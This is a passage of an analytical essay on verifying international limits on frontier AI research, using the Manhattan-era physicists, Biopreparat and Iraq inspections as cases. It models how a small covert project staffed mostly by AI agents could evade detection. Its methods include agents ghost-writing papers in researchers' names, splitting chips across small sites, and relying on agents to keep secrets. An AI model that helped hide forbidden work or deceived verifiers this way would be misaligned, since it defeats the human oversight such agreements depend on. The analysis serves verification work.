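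A specialist also knew who the leading physicists were. Peierls had been an assistant to Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known theoretical physicist. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview*, he said of Zurich in 1929 that there were fewer people then, so those at different institutions knew one another. He could read a lecture list and know whose absence would matter.

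Frontier AI research meets these conditions only in part. Outsiders can still list the prominent researchers and would notice if many of them vanished. But the field is much larger than nuclear physics was. A single well-known model can have hundreds of credited contributors, most of whom are little known outside the company. Researchers also change employers often, and one who moves from a university to a company may stop publishing simply because the new employer does not allow it.

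The leading AI companies no longer routinely publish their research. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, which built its reputation partly on published research, had tightened its internal review and begun to delay papers on generative AI that it considered strategically important. Anthropic likewise kept METR's published assessment free of details that could help its rivals. A company hiding forbidden work could also cite competition as its reason for secrecy.

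Some developers still publish their methods. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *Nature* how it trained its R1 model. If a company that usually publishes its methods suddenly stopped, that would deserve attention.

### Silence from a laboratory that publishes little

The value of silence depends on how often the laboratory used to publish, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose an honest laboratory publishes papers on training methods at random times, averaging *r* a year. The chance that it publishes none in six months is e^(−r/2). Suppose also that 5% of honest laboratories have stopped publishing on the subject altogether for commercial reasons, and that a cheating laboratory always stops. The likelihood ratio, which compares how often cheaters and compliers go silent, is then:

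likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−r/2))

| Usual papers a year | Honest laboratories silent for six months | Likelihood ratio | Chance of cheating, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 20 | 69% |
| 4 | 18% | 5.6 | 38% |
| 1 | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |

Six months of silence from the first laboratory would justify an inquiry, but the same silence from the third is close to worthless as evidence, and waiting longer strengthens it only slowly. If half of all honest laboratories had stopped publishing for commercial reasons, the ratio could never exceed 2, however much the laboratory had published before.

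The model also makes the verifier's task easier than it may be in practice, because a real cheater might keep publishing. Lowenhaupt gives an example from the Soviet programme. In 1947 and 1948 a Moscow chemist published papers on "skeleton catalysts". They looked like ordinary chemistry until a defector described how the chemist's institute had been trying to make porous metal membranes for separating uranium isotopes. The method for making the membranes was the same as the one published for the catalysts.

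An agreement on AI research would create a further difficulty that Flyorov did not face. If it banned work on better training methods, complying laboratories would have nothing to publish on the subject, so a verifier would expect silence from complying and cheating laboratories alike. It would be more useful to ask, as Peierls did, where the people who used to do the research are now and what they are publishing instead.

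### Papers written by AI

AI systems make that question harder to answer from publication records. In 2025 a paper written by a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The company had arranged the test with the organisers and withdrew the paper afterwards. In the same year, because AI tools had made survey articles and position papers so easy to produce, the preprint server where most computer scientists post their work began requiring those in computer science to pass peer review before it would accept them.

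Paper counts become a less reliable sign of secret work when AI makes papers easier to write. A laboratory whose 50 researchers each publish two papers a year produces 100 in total. If it moves ten researchers to a secret project, its output should fall to 80. But if AI tools help the other 40 publish two and a half papers each, the total is still 100. A verifier who counted papers by author would notice the ten missing researchers, so the laboratory could have AI agents write papers in their names. Those papers would have to satisfy specialists but would not have to contain the project's real results.

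### What an automated project would leave unpublished

The American physicists withheld work that someone was expecting. Anderson's measurements were part of a doctoral thesis that was already in proof when Szilard persuaded him to hold it back. Szilard worried that young physicists were giving up the chance to make a name for themselves, and he suggested paying them extra to make up for it. Withholding this kind of work leaves a gap in a scientist's career that colleagues may notice or hear complaints about.

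AI agents have no careers, so if they did most of the work in a covert AI project, they would have no earlier papers to compare with their present silence and no former colleagues to notice their absence from conferences. The unpublished output would be code, training methods, records of experiments and the weights of new models. Companies already keep most of this private, so outsiders wouldn't expect to see it.

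Monitors could still notice if the people in charge disappeared from public life, especially if the project needed well-known researchers to choose its direction. But those people might not have to disappear. Peierls could be reassured that German physicists were still lecturing because a crash programme in the 1940s would have needed them full time. A researcher who leaves the daily experiments to AI agents could keep teaching, attending the usual conferences and publishing on permitted subjects, so the modern equivalent of a lecture list would show nothing unusual.

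## Biopreparat: a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff

A state can hide weapons scientists without removing them from public life if it gives their whole workplace a cover story. The Soviet Union did this with Biopreparat, an agency founded in 1973 that officially worked on medicines and biotechnology but mainly developed biological weapons. Ken Alibek, once its second-in-command, says in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that no scientist or technician defected in the programme's first fifteen years. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but learned its size only after the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes defected in 1989.

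### A weapons agency with civilian cover

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while it was agreeing to ban such weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following April, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. Britain's draft had provided for on-site inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed that provision.

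Biopreparat's cover was hard to break because some of its civilian work was real. Its plant at Omutninsk, in western Russia, made pesticides. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of the agency's 52 sites.

Estimates of the whole programme's staff agree more closely than estimates of Biopreparat's share. Alibek estimates that the programme employed more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, about 30,000 of them at Biopreparat. Davis puts Biopreparat's network at 50,000 or more, with perhaps another 15,000 in the Defence Ministry's own facilities. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history, put the total at 65,000, according to the review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

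An accurate headcount would not have exposed the agency on its own, because a large country's drug industry could plausibly employ 30,000 people. Their low civilian output was the suspicious fact. If 15% of their work was civilian, they would have produced only as much for civilians as about 4,500 people would in a purely civilian industry.

The agency kept its secret partly by telling its own staff very little. A recruiter who visited Alibek's medical school in 1975 interviewed him for less than ten minutes, said the job had something to do with biological defence, and told him not to mention the conversation even to his parents. The letter assigning him to Omutninsk gave only a post office box. Later, at headquarters, he carried two identity documents, one describing him as a civilian. Zilinskas (2016) adds in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that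 the programme was kept more secret than even nuclear weapons because it was illegal.

Staff who thought they were defending their country against a cheating enemy also had little reason to report a violation. At Omutninsk, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Alibek that a treaty banned biological weapons but that the Americans were breaking it, and Alibek believed him. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had sat through similar briefings, although some found them crude.

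### Warnings before 1989

The most serious early warning came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 68 people. Compound 19 belonged to the Defence Ministry, not Biopreparat, but proof that it made weapons would have exposed a breach of the treaty.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the news came out. In October 1979, a Frankfurt newspaper with links to Soviet émigrés briefly reported a germ accident. The CIA had heard a similar rumour from an émigré but judged the evidence insufficient. When more detailed reports appeared in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. The satellites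 had recorded this evidence at the time, but analysts recognised it only after people told them where to look.

The Soviet government blamed the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and foreigners could not enter the city to check. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, and he doubted its sources, most of whom were repeating what Soviet doctors had said. An American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The US government also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which investigators could not substantiate. In 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

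Meselson changed his mind after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. This identified the source of the spores but not whether they were for defensive research, which the treaty allows. Meselson's team estimated that no more than about a gram had escaped, an amount a defensive laboratory might have held. American weapons specialists thought kilograms had escaped, which would suggest production. Alibek later supported the specialists' view, saying that Compound 19 made anthrax on an industrial scale.

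After the accident, the Soviet Union built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to replace the lost production. The plant could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later visits, wrote in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States had an impressive catalogue of intelligence on Soviet violations by the mid-1980s. But the catalogue did not persuade senior policymakers. Christopher Davis, who joined British defence intelligence in 1987, blames "nuclear blindness", the assumption that only nuclear weapons mattered. After 1972, Western governments had moved or retired their specialists and closed intelligence desks. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he recalled that officials' worries about Soviet compliance had met with a lot of "cold water".

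The Soviet Union could also answer specific accusations with partial truths. When an American diplomatic message named Omutninsk as a weapons site, Alibek told a Soviet government commission that the plant made pesticides. The foreign ministry official chairing the commission did not believe him, but the ministry kept sending denials to Washington.

### What Pasechnik and Alibek revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, which worked on turning microbes into fine powders and spreading them from cruise missiles. In October 1989 he travelled to France at the invitation of a French company and, instead of flying home, defected to Britain.

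Pasechnik told the British that Biopreparat was a vast weapons organisation developing genetically engineered microbes. In his first press interview, with The Spectator (1993), he described work on a strain of plague that would resist the antibiotics Western doctors might use. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), British officials treated his information with caution at first because little was known about him in the West.

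His evidence still gave Western leaders enough detail to challenge Moscow, although President George H. W. Bush did not raise it when he met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that December. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to date the formal British and American protest to 14 May 1990. The papers show that senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed how to maintain the cover-up. In August Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

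Alibek was still helping with that cover-up. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet team, which saw run-down storage bunkers and derelict weapon-filling lines. According to The Independent, he traces his change of mind to this trip. He defected to the United States in 1992 and spent a year answering the CIA's questions. Kelly says Alibek had a better overview of Biopreparat than Pasechnik, and could confirm that Soviet officials had deceived the Western visitors.

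Alibek was less reliable on matters outside his own work. He describes a 1988 meeting at which officers planned to load anthrax onto SS-18 intercontinental missiles, and Davis writes that missiles carrying plague were available before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises, from notes, a talk at which Leitenberg said that Soviet scientists had worked on the idea but eventually dropped it. Alibek's own account suggests caution, since he says that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would deploy its weapons and that he had never before met anyone from the unit responsible.

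### What the visits found

In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes. The two governments chose institutes that Pasechnik knew well, so the team could compare what it saw with his description. But the Soviet side had used the long negotiations to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. By 1988 Biopreparat had written a manual of answers to inspectors' likely questions, which workers had to memorise.

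The preparation did not fully work. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne microbes. At Pasechnik's old institute, staff said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. Alibek writes that the institute had developed a mill that used a blast of air to turn bacteria and viruses into powder. Visitors who had not spoken to an insider would have found it harder to reject the staff's explanation.

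In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Political change led to this admission, which the visits alone had not produced. In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to non-military sites. In 1993 and 1994, British and American teams went to Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, for a second time, Obolensk. At the first three they found signs of activity since 1975 that were hard to explain as civilian work, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

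Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites and established Soviet violations up to 1991, but produced no "smoking gun". Almost all the equipment could have had a peaceful use, so judging its purpose depended on the insiders' accounts and on officials' poor explanations.

Russia also demanded return visits. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted Russian inspectors only after the American vice-president intervened. Kelly says the industry's angry reaction to the visits contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a verification system for the treaty.

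### Why the defectors were so useful

Biopreparat is strong evidence that a large staff does not guarantee exposure. Its employees heard the same briefings and feared the same security service, so their decisions about whether to talk were not independent. An AI company in an open society would find it harder to control its staff, who can resign, travel and speak to reporters. Some people who had worked in the Soviet programme did talk after leaving the country. Wampler and Blanton include an unsigned 1992 memorandum whose author had collected their accounts for years. By Kelly's account, it still took Pasechnik to get senior policymakers' attention.

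Pasechnik and Alibek stood out because they had managed large parts of the programme. A technician could have described one laboratory, but Pasechnik knew what several institutes did, and Alibek knew about budgets, production plans and the lies prepared for inspectors. The people who still set priorities at a highly automated AI laboratory would probably have similarly broad knowledge. The loss of junior staff would therefore deprive a verifier of less information than the fall in headcount suggests, provided at least one remaining insider was willing to talk.

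Staff who were willing to talk also needed a chance to get out, because Soviet citizens could not freely leave the country. Pasechnik escaped on a business trip that Alibek had approved. Alibek returned home from his trip to the United States and left for good the following year, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The defectors also needed governments that could judge what they said and would act on it. Britain still had specialists such as Davis and Kelly despite the earlier cuts, but Davis says technical experts needed until 1991 to persuade their own governments that the threat was real, and biological weapons had to compete for attention with German reunification and the break-up of the Soviet Union.

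Finally, Gorbachev had agreed to let Western experts in, so they could visit the sites the defectors described. Kelly thinks such an investigation would have been inconceivable in earlier years. If a defector had told the same story in 1980, Western governments might have had only another allegation that Moscow could deny.

The Defence Ministry's own laboratories show how much depended on these conditions. Zilinskas writes that none of the officers who ran the weapons programme has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Russia never let the British and American teams into the military sites, and the talks on access ended in 1996. In 2014, Leitenberg wrote that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, who had no way of knowing whether weapons development continued there.

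## A covert AI project with few people and many AI agents

Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom could have exposed it. If AI agents did most of the research, a covert AI project might need only a few dozen researchers, leaving far fewer people who could reveal it. But the project would also need builders, guards and technicians for its computers, so its total staff might still be large.

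### The chance of a leak

Suppose each member of a project has the same probability, *p*, of revealing it in any given year, and that members decide independently. The chance that one member stays silent for a year is 1 − p. If the project has N members and runs for T years, the secret has to survive N × T person-years, so the chance that nobody talks is (1 − p)^(N × T). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

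chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking each year, a three-year project with 2,000 people has about a 45% chance of a leak. With 20 people, the chance is about 0.6%. It would reach 45% only if each of the 20 had about a 1% chance of leaking each year, a hundred times the original risk.

Twenty people cannot yet do the work of 2,000, even with good agents. Suppose an agent-workday is worth 0.4 human workdays, roughly what Anthropic's experiment with a group of Claude agents implies. To match a staff of 2,000, each of the 20 would need about 250 agent-workdays a day. OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 each in October 2026. But a covert team might not need to match a whole company, because it could start from published methods.

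### Estimating how often people talk

The result depends heavily on *p*, for which there is little data. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated *p* from three American secrets that insiders exposed. He wanted to know whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret for as long as their believers suppose.

One of the three secrets was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that up to 30,000 people had kept it secret for six years. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become the standard cure. Grimes assumed that up to 6,700 people had kept this secret for 25 years. The last was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which was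 exposed six years after the first internal warnings. Grimes assumed that 500 people had known about it.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to the yearly risk per person. The answer was about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. Putting these rates into the basic formula gives very different results for a large project:

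| Yearly risk per person | 20 people for three years | 2,000 people for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 in a million (PRISM) | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| 100 in a million (the example above) | 0.6% | 45% |
| 245 in a million (FBI) | 1.5% | 77% |

A team of 20 would probably keep its secret even at the highest of these rates, so a verifier who relied on leaks alone would almost always miss it.

The estimates are rough because nobody knows how many people knew each secret. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. If only 3,000 knew, the risk per person would be ten times as high. Grimes chose high headcounts to keep the estimated risk per person low, which favours the conspirators.

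A more serious objection is that Grimes fitted the model only to secrets that came out. The sample leaves out secrets that held, so the estimated risk may be too high. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks the generous headcounts outweigh it, and adds that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. The same objection applies to Watergate, which people know about only because it came out. All three cases used to fit the model also come from a country with a free press. Over fifteen years in which none of Biopreparat's scientists or technicians defected, a staff of that size would have produced about 110 leaks at the FBI rate and about two at the PRISM rate.

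The figures here come from the original version of the paper, which the journal later corrected. In that version, Grimes treated the chance of a leak within a year as the average number of leaks a year. Because a probability cannot exceed one, the model understates the risk for very large groups, which can average more than one leak a year. For a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people, Grimes calculated that exposure would become 95% likely after 3.7 years, while the basic formula gives 1.8 years. For a team of 20, the two methods give almost the same answer.

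### Loyalty and knowledge in a small team

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, but at Biopreparat these decisions were not independent. Suppose half of all projects have perfectly loyal staff, while in the other half each person's yearly risk of talking is 2 in 10,000. The average risk is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a leak over three years falls from 45% to 35% for a staff of 2,000, while it stays at about 0.6% for a staff of 20. The basic formula therefore somewhat exaggerates how much a cheating state gains by cutting its staff.

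A state can pick the members of a small team for loyalty. They also have more to fear from leaking, because investigators would have only 20 suspects.

But each member of a small team is likely to know more about the project. Grimes points out that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception count as potential leakers, and most staff in a large project that divides up its work may not have that knowledge. If one in ten of the 2,000 knows enough to expose the project, there are 200 potential leakers and the chance of a damaging leak is about 6%. If all 20 members of the small team know enough, the chance for their project is still 0.6%. The large project is then about ten times as likely to be exposed as the small one, compared with 75 times in the first calculation.

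More people can know about the project than work on it at any one time. People who leave still remember what it was doing, as do researchers who learned too much about it before turning down a job. If a team of 20 replaces a quarter of its members each year, 30 people will have belonged to it by the start of the third year. These extra people raise the risk of exposure, but not nearly enough to make up for the loss of 2,000 staff.

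### Whether AI agents keep secrets better than people

Each researcher a project hires might become disillusioned, boast to a friend or defect on a business trip. An AI agent doesn't ordinarily do any of these things, and its operator decides what it can connect to. Adding a thousand agents could therefore increase the project's research effort without increasing N in the leak formula.

This would matter most in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research would produce better systems, which would then do the research faster. A project that relied on people for each step would have to recruit more of them as it grew, but if agents did the work, its capabilities could grow rapidly while the number of human witnesses stayed the same.

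Relying on AI agents could also make a covert project easier to expose, because agents create records. People can carry out part of a project in conversation and from memory, but agents work through instructions, code and logs on computers. An insider who copied those files, or a foreign agency that broke into the network, could get a fuller account than any one researcher could give. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes cyber operations among its verification methods and suggests aiming them at AI developers, data centres and chip producers. A project with few people and many agents may therefore have fewer leaks, but each leak could reveal more.

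An AI agent might also refuse forbidden work or try to report it. The leak formula doesn't apply here, because copies of one model tend to behave alike and so aren't independent chances of a leak. If the model tends to refuse, the project has a problem from the first day; otherwise, more copies add little risk. Refusal or reporting could hinder a small group that depends on another company's model, but would be less of an obstacle to a state that trains its own.

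In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, argues that AI will make human spies more important. Mulligan expects AI to make technical collection cheap and accessible but also to flood the world with noise and disinformation, which would make a trusted person with direct knowledge more valuable. AI may also weaken the security of electronic communications, which would be a particular problem for a project whose workers are mostly AI agents. But a team of 20 offers few people to recruit, so a valuable source may still be hard to find. Mulligan also notes that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where case officers will operate, which would help a state protect the team.

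### How much computing power the research needs

A covert project can be smaller if the forbidden research doesn't need many chips. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips. But they think a project to develop an alternative kind of machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

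The usual counterargument is that researchers have to test ideas at scale. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and some methods help only in large models. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, one commenter estimated, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another thought researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that is right, a limit on large data centres would not be enough.

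A simple example suggests that both sides may be partly right. Suppose a laboratory screens 100 ideas in experiments that each use a thousandth of the computing power of a full training run. Together, the experiments use a tenth of the computing power of one full run. Testing the two most promising ideas at full scale would then take 20 times as much computing power as the screening. A covert project could therefore look for ideas with little computing power, but would need much more hardware to find out which of them work in a frontier model.

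That hardware requirement also falls as algorithms improve. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement therefore has to keep lowering its thresholds. With each reduction, verifiers have to look for smaller sites that have fewer staff. *Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, agreements between rivals who do not trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

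### Plan A's estimates of a hidden project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published Plan A, a recommendation in the form of a story, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply, move existing AI chips to data centres that both sides can audit, and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The plan assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can.

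According to Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, the group expects the two governments to find all but 1.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and the rest can be traced through sales records. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the plan competently.

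The group measures computing power in H100 equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Its median estimate for the hidden stock has been about 1.5 million, before any allowance for detection. In one branch of the story, the covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents when the world has 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research. Legal research would then have about 200 times as much computing power as the covert project.

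This gap is central to the plan's defence against cheating. The plan slows work on algorithms and lets legal projects advance mainly by adding chips, because algorithms can spread to a covert project more easily than chips can. Alexander reports that, by the group's calculation, the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. Rodriguez and Cox likewise say in a podcast summary of the plan that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

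The estimate depends on how well the algorithms stay under control. Plan A would make companies publish their research, partly to weaken their incentive to invest in better algorithms. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario under this rule in which someone publishes a way for models to keep learning while in use. Companies around the world notice, regulators disagree about the risk, and any covert project receives what the essay calls "a huge gift". A few such publications could shorten the estimated decade considerably, because the project would benefit from large-scale testing that others had paid for.

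Estimates based on public sources suggest that the hidden share could be larger than 1.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or around 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Plan A's governments could do better because they would have manufacturers' records and inspectors in the factories, but 98.5% is an untested forecast of what they could achieve.

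Members of the AI Futures Project are unsure how likely detection is. One thought it very likely that somebody would discover a project with 500,000 H100 equivalents. But in the story, governments do not become fully confident that no such project exists until around 2040, with the help of reliable lie detectors and better ways to verify how data centres use their chips. Even a plan built around chips therefore relies partly on questioning people.

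In the same online discussion, a commenter proposed that governments instead dismantle the chip supply chain. A member of the AI Futures Project objected that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little under Plan A but might matter more if the world had stopped making chips, because the covert project could keep improving its algorithms while talks about restarting legal AI development dragged on. The commenter guessed that, under the alternative plan, espionage would have more than a 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. The commenter also believed that most chips break after about five years, which would hurt a long-running project that could not replace them.

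### Builders, guards and technicians

Twenty people would struggle to run the hidden computers in these estimates. A project with 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts, well over half the output of a large nuclear reactor, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000. People have to build and guard the sites, supply the power and replace failed parts. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including administrators, soldiers and construction workers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*.

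Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre of 10,000 H100 equivalents or more if nobody has tried to conceal it, mainly because of its cooling equipment. Smaller data centres start to look like ordinary commercial buildings. This threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If a state tries to conceal its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

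To stay within that range, a project with 500,000 H100 equivalents would need at least five sites, or 50 if each had 10,000. Suppose it has 50 sites, each with 20 technicians and guards, plus 20 researchers, for a total of 1,020 people. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak over three years is 26%, compared with 0.6% for the researchers alone. Over the decade that Plan A estimates the project would need, it rises to 64%, compared with 2%. The staffing figure is only an illustration, but for any similar number, nearly all of the risk comes from people who do no research.

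Under an agreement like Plan A, every large group of AI chips has to be in a licensed data centre, so a large group anywhere else is a violation whatever the chips are used for. A technician who reports the address of an unlicensed site has told the verifier enough to justify an inspection. A guard may not know what the computers are for, but that would be a serious limitation only if the verifier had to prove the site's purpose, as in the Soviet biological weapons case.

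Such a report would also save inspectors a lot of searching. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Inspectors could eventually visit every site in the first group, but not every site in the second, let alone the millions of other commercial buildings with similar power use.

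Support staff are much less useful for detecting a project that needs only a few hundred chips. It would have few technicians, and the chips might be part of a legal data centre whose staff had no reason to suspect anything. If an important advance in algorithms required only modest hardware, the researchers might be the only witnesses.

### Looking for the researchers

Verifiers could try to find those researchers without waiting for one of them to talk. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and say that many people in the field believe only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A covert project that recruited 20 people from a group of 500 would take 4% of them, and their colleagues might notice. But if agents supplied most of the expertise, the project could recruit its 20 people from a much larger group, such as the roughly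 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences, and take only about 0.03% of them.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies begin with the people and organisations most likely to do restricted research. Agencies would interview researchers and those close to them, and examine financial records for signs of hiring or chip rental. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence gathering as highly feasible and usable in less than a year. It can work even when the chance of a spontaneous leak is tiny, because the agency chooses whom to approach. Protecting people who report a project would make those approaches more likely to succeed.

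The 2026 paper also suggests sting operations, in which agents of the verifying side pose as recruiters for a covert project or as customers seeking chips for one. These could catch researchers and chip owners willing to break the rules, and they might also make real recruiting riskier. A researcher who received a real offer would have to consider that it might be a trap, and the safest response would be to report it. Each real offer could then create a witness outside the project's control, and even a project that wants only 20 people may have to approach many more.

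## Interviews with Iraq's weapons scientists, 1991 to 2004

A verifier who can name the people in a weapons programme can ask to question them instead of waiting for one of them to talk. United Nations inspectors did this in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and again in the months before the American-led invasion of March 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq's early accounts of these programmes were often false and its later ones were mostly true, but the inspectors had great trouble telling the true accounts from the false ones.

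The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) investigated Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes until its inspectors left in December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), had inspectors in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. The IAEA investigated the nuclear programme in both periods.

### Questioning scientists and checking their answers

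In an exchange of letters in May 1991, Iraq agreed to let inspectors conduct interviews, enter sites without notice, copy records and take samples, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). UNSCOM (1999) later listed interviews among the five main forms of its work. Inspectors asked who had worked where, how much Iraq had produced, what had happened to the output and why earlier answers had been wrong.

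UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that inspectors sometimes asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer, and that this was unproductive. Some recordings were unintelligible, and inspectors who compared notes afterwards found they had interpreted the same answers very differently. Inspectors also had to choose their words so that a scientist who made a slip would not suffer for it.

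According to the Project on Defense Alternatives, the inspectors' basic method was to build an account of each programme from documents, interviews and defectors' reports, then test it against sites and physical evidence. They used this method to investigate VX, a nerve agent on which Iraq had declared only laboratory research in 1991. Purchase records then showed that Iraq had bought large quantities of the ingredients, and former suppliers helped confirm this. Searches found some documents, interviews with scientists and technicians exposed gaps in Iraq's declaration, and defectors described how Iraq had put VX into weapons.

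In 1996 Iraq admitted that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of its key ingredients, and had acquired some 650 tonnes of other ingredients, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). Inspectors found chemical proof only in 1997, when they detected traces of VX on factory equipment after learning which plant had made it. The interviews were useful because the inspectors could compare them with purchase records, so a scientist who described a small laboratory project had to explain hundreds of tonnes of chemicals.

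Interviews were less useful when Iraq prepared the interviewees. For six years, until August 1997, Iraq gave a misleading account of its missile launchers and coached interviewees to support it, according to a text in the Iraq collection of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Their answers therefore could not corroborate one another.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan. On 22 August UNSCOM chairman Rolf Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA, and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM questioned him in Amman for about three hours. Smidovich's notes survive as UNSCOM's *Note for the File*.

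Kamel confirmed that Iraq had developed centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, at Rashdiyah, and said Iraq had named a different site to divert attention. He reported that a security unit was hiding two Russian missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme, and that staff had been told to take documents home. When Zifferero showed him a document that Kamel had supposedly received as minister, Kamel pointed out its mistakes, and both agreed that it was a forgery.

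Some of Kamel's confirmations were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the inspectors had supplied the facts. When he said there had been very few missile warheads with biological agents, Ekeus suggested 25 and Kamel agreed. Zifferero prompted him with the name of a nuclear site, and Smidovich prompted him with the name of a scientist. An interviewee who accepts such a suggestion may know it is correct or may be going along with it.

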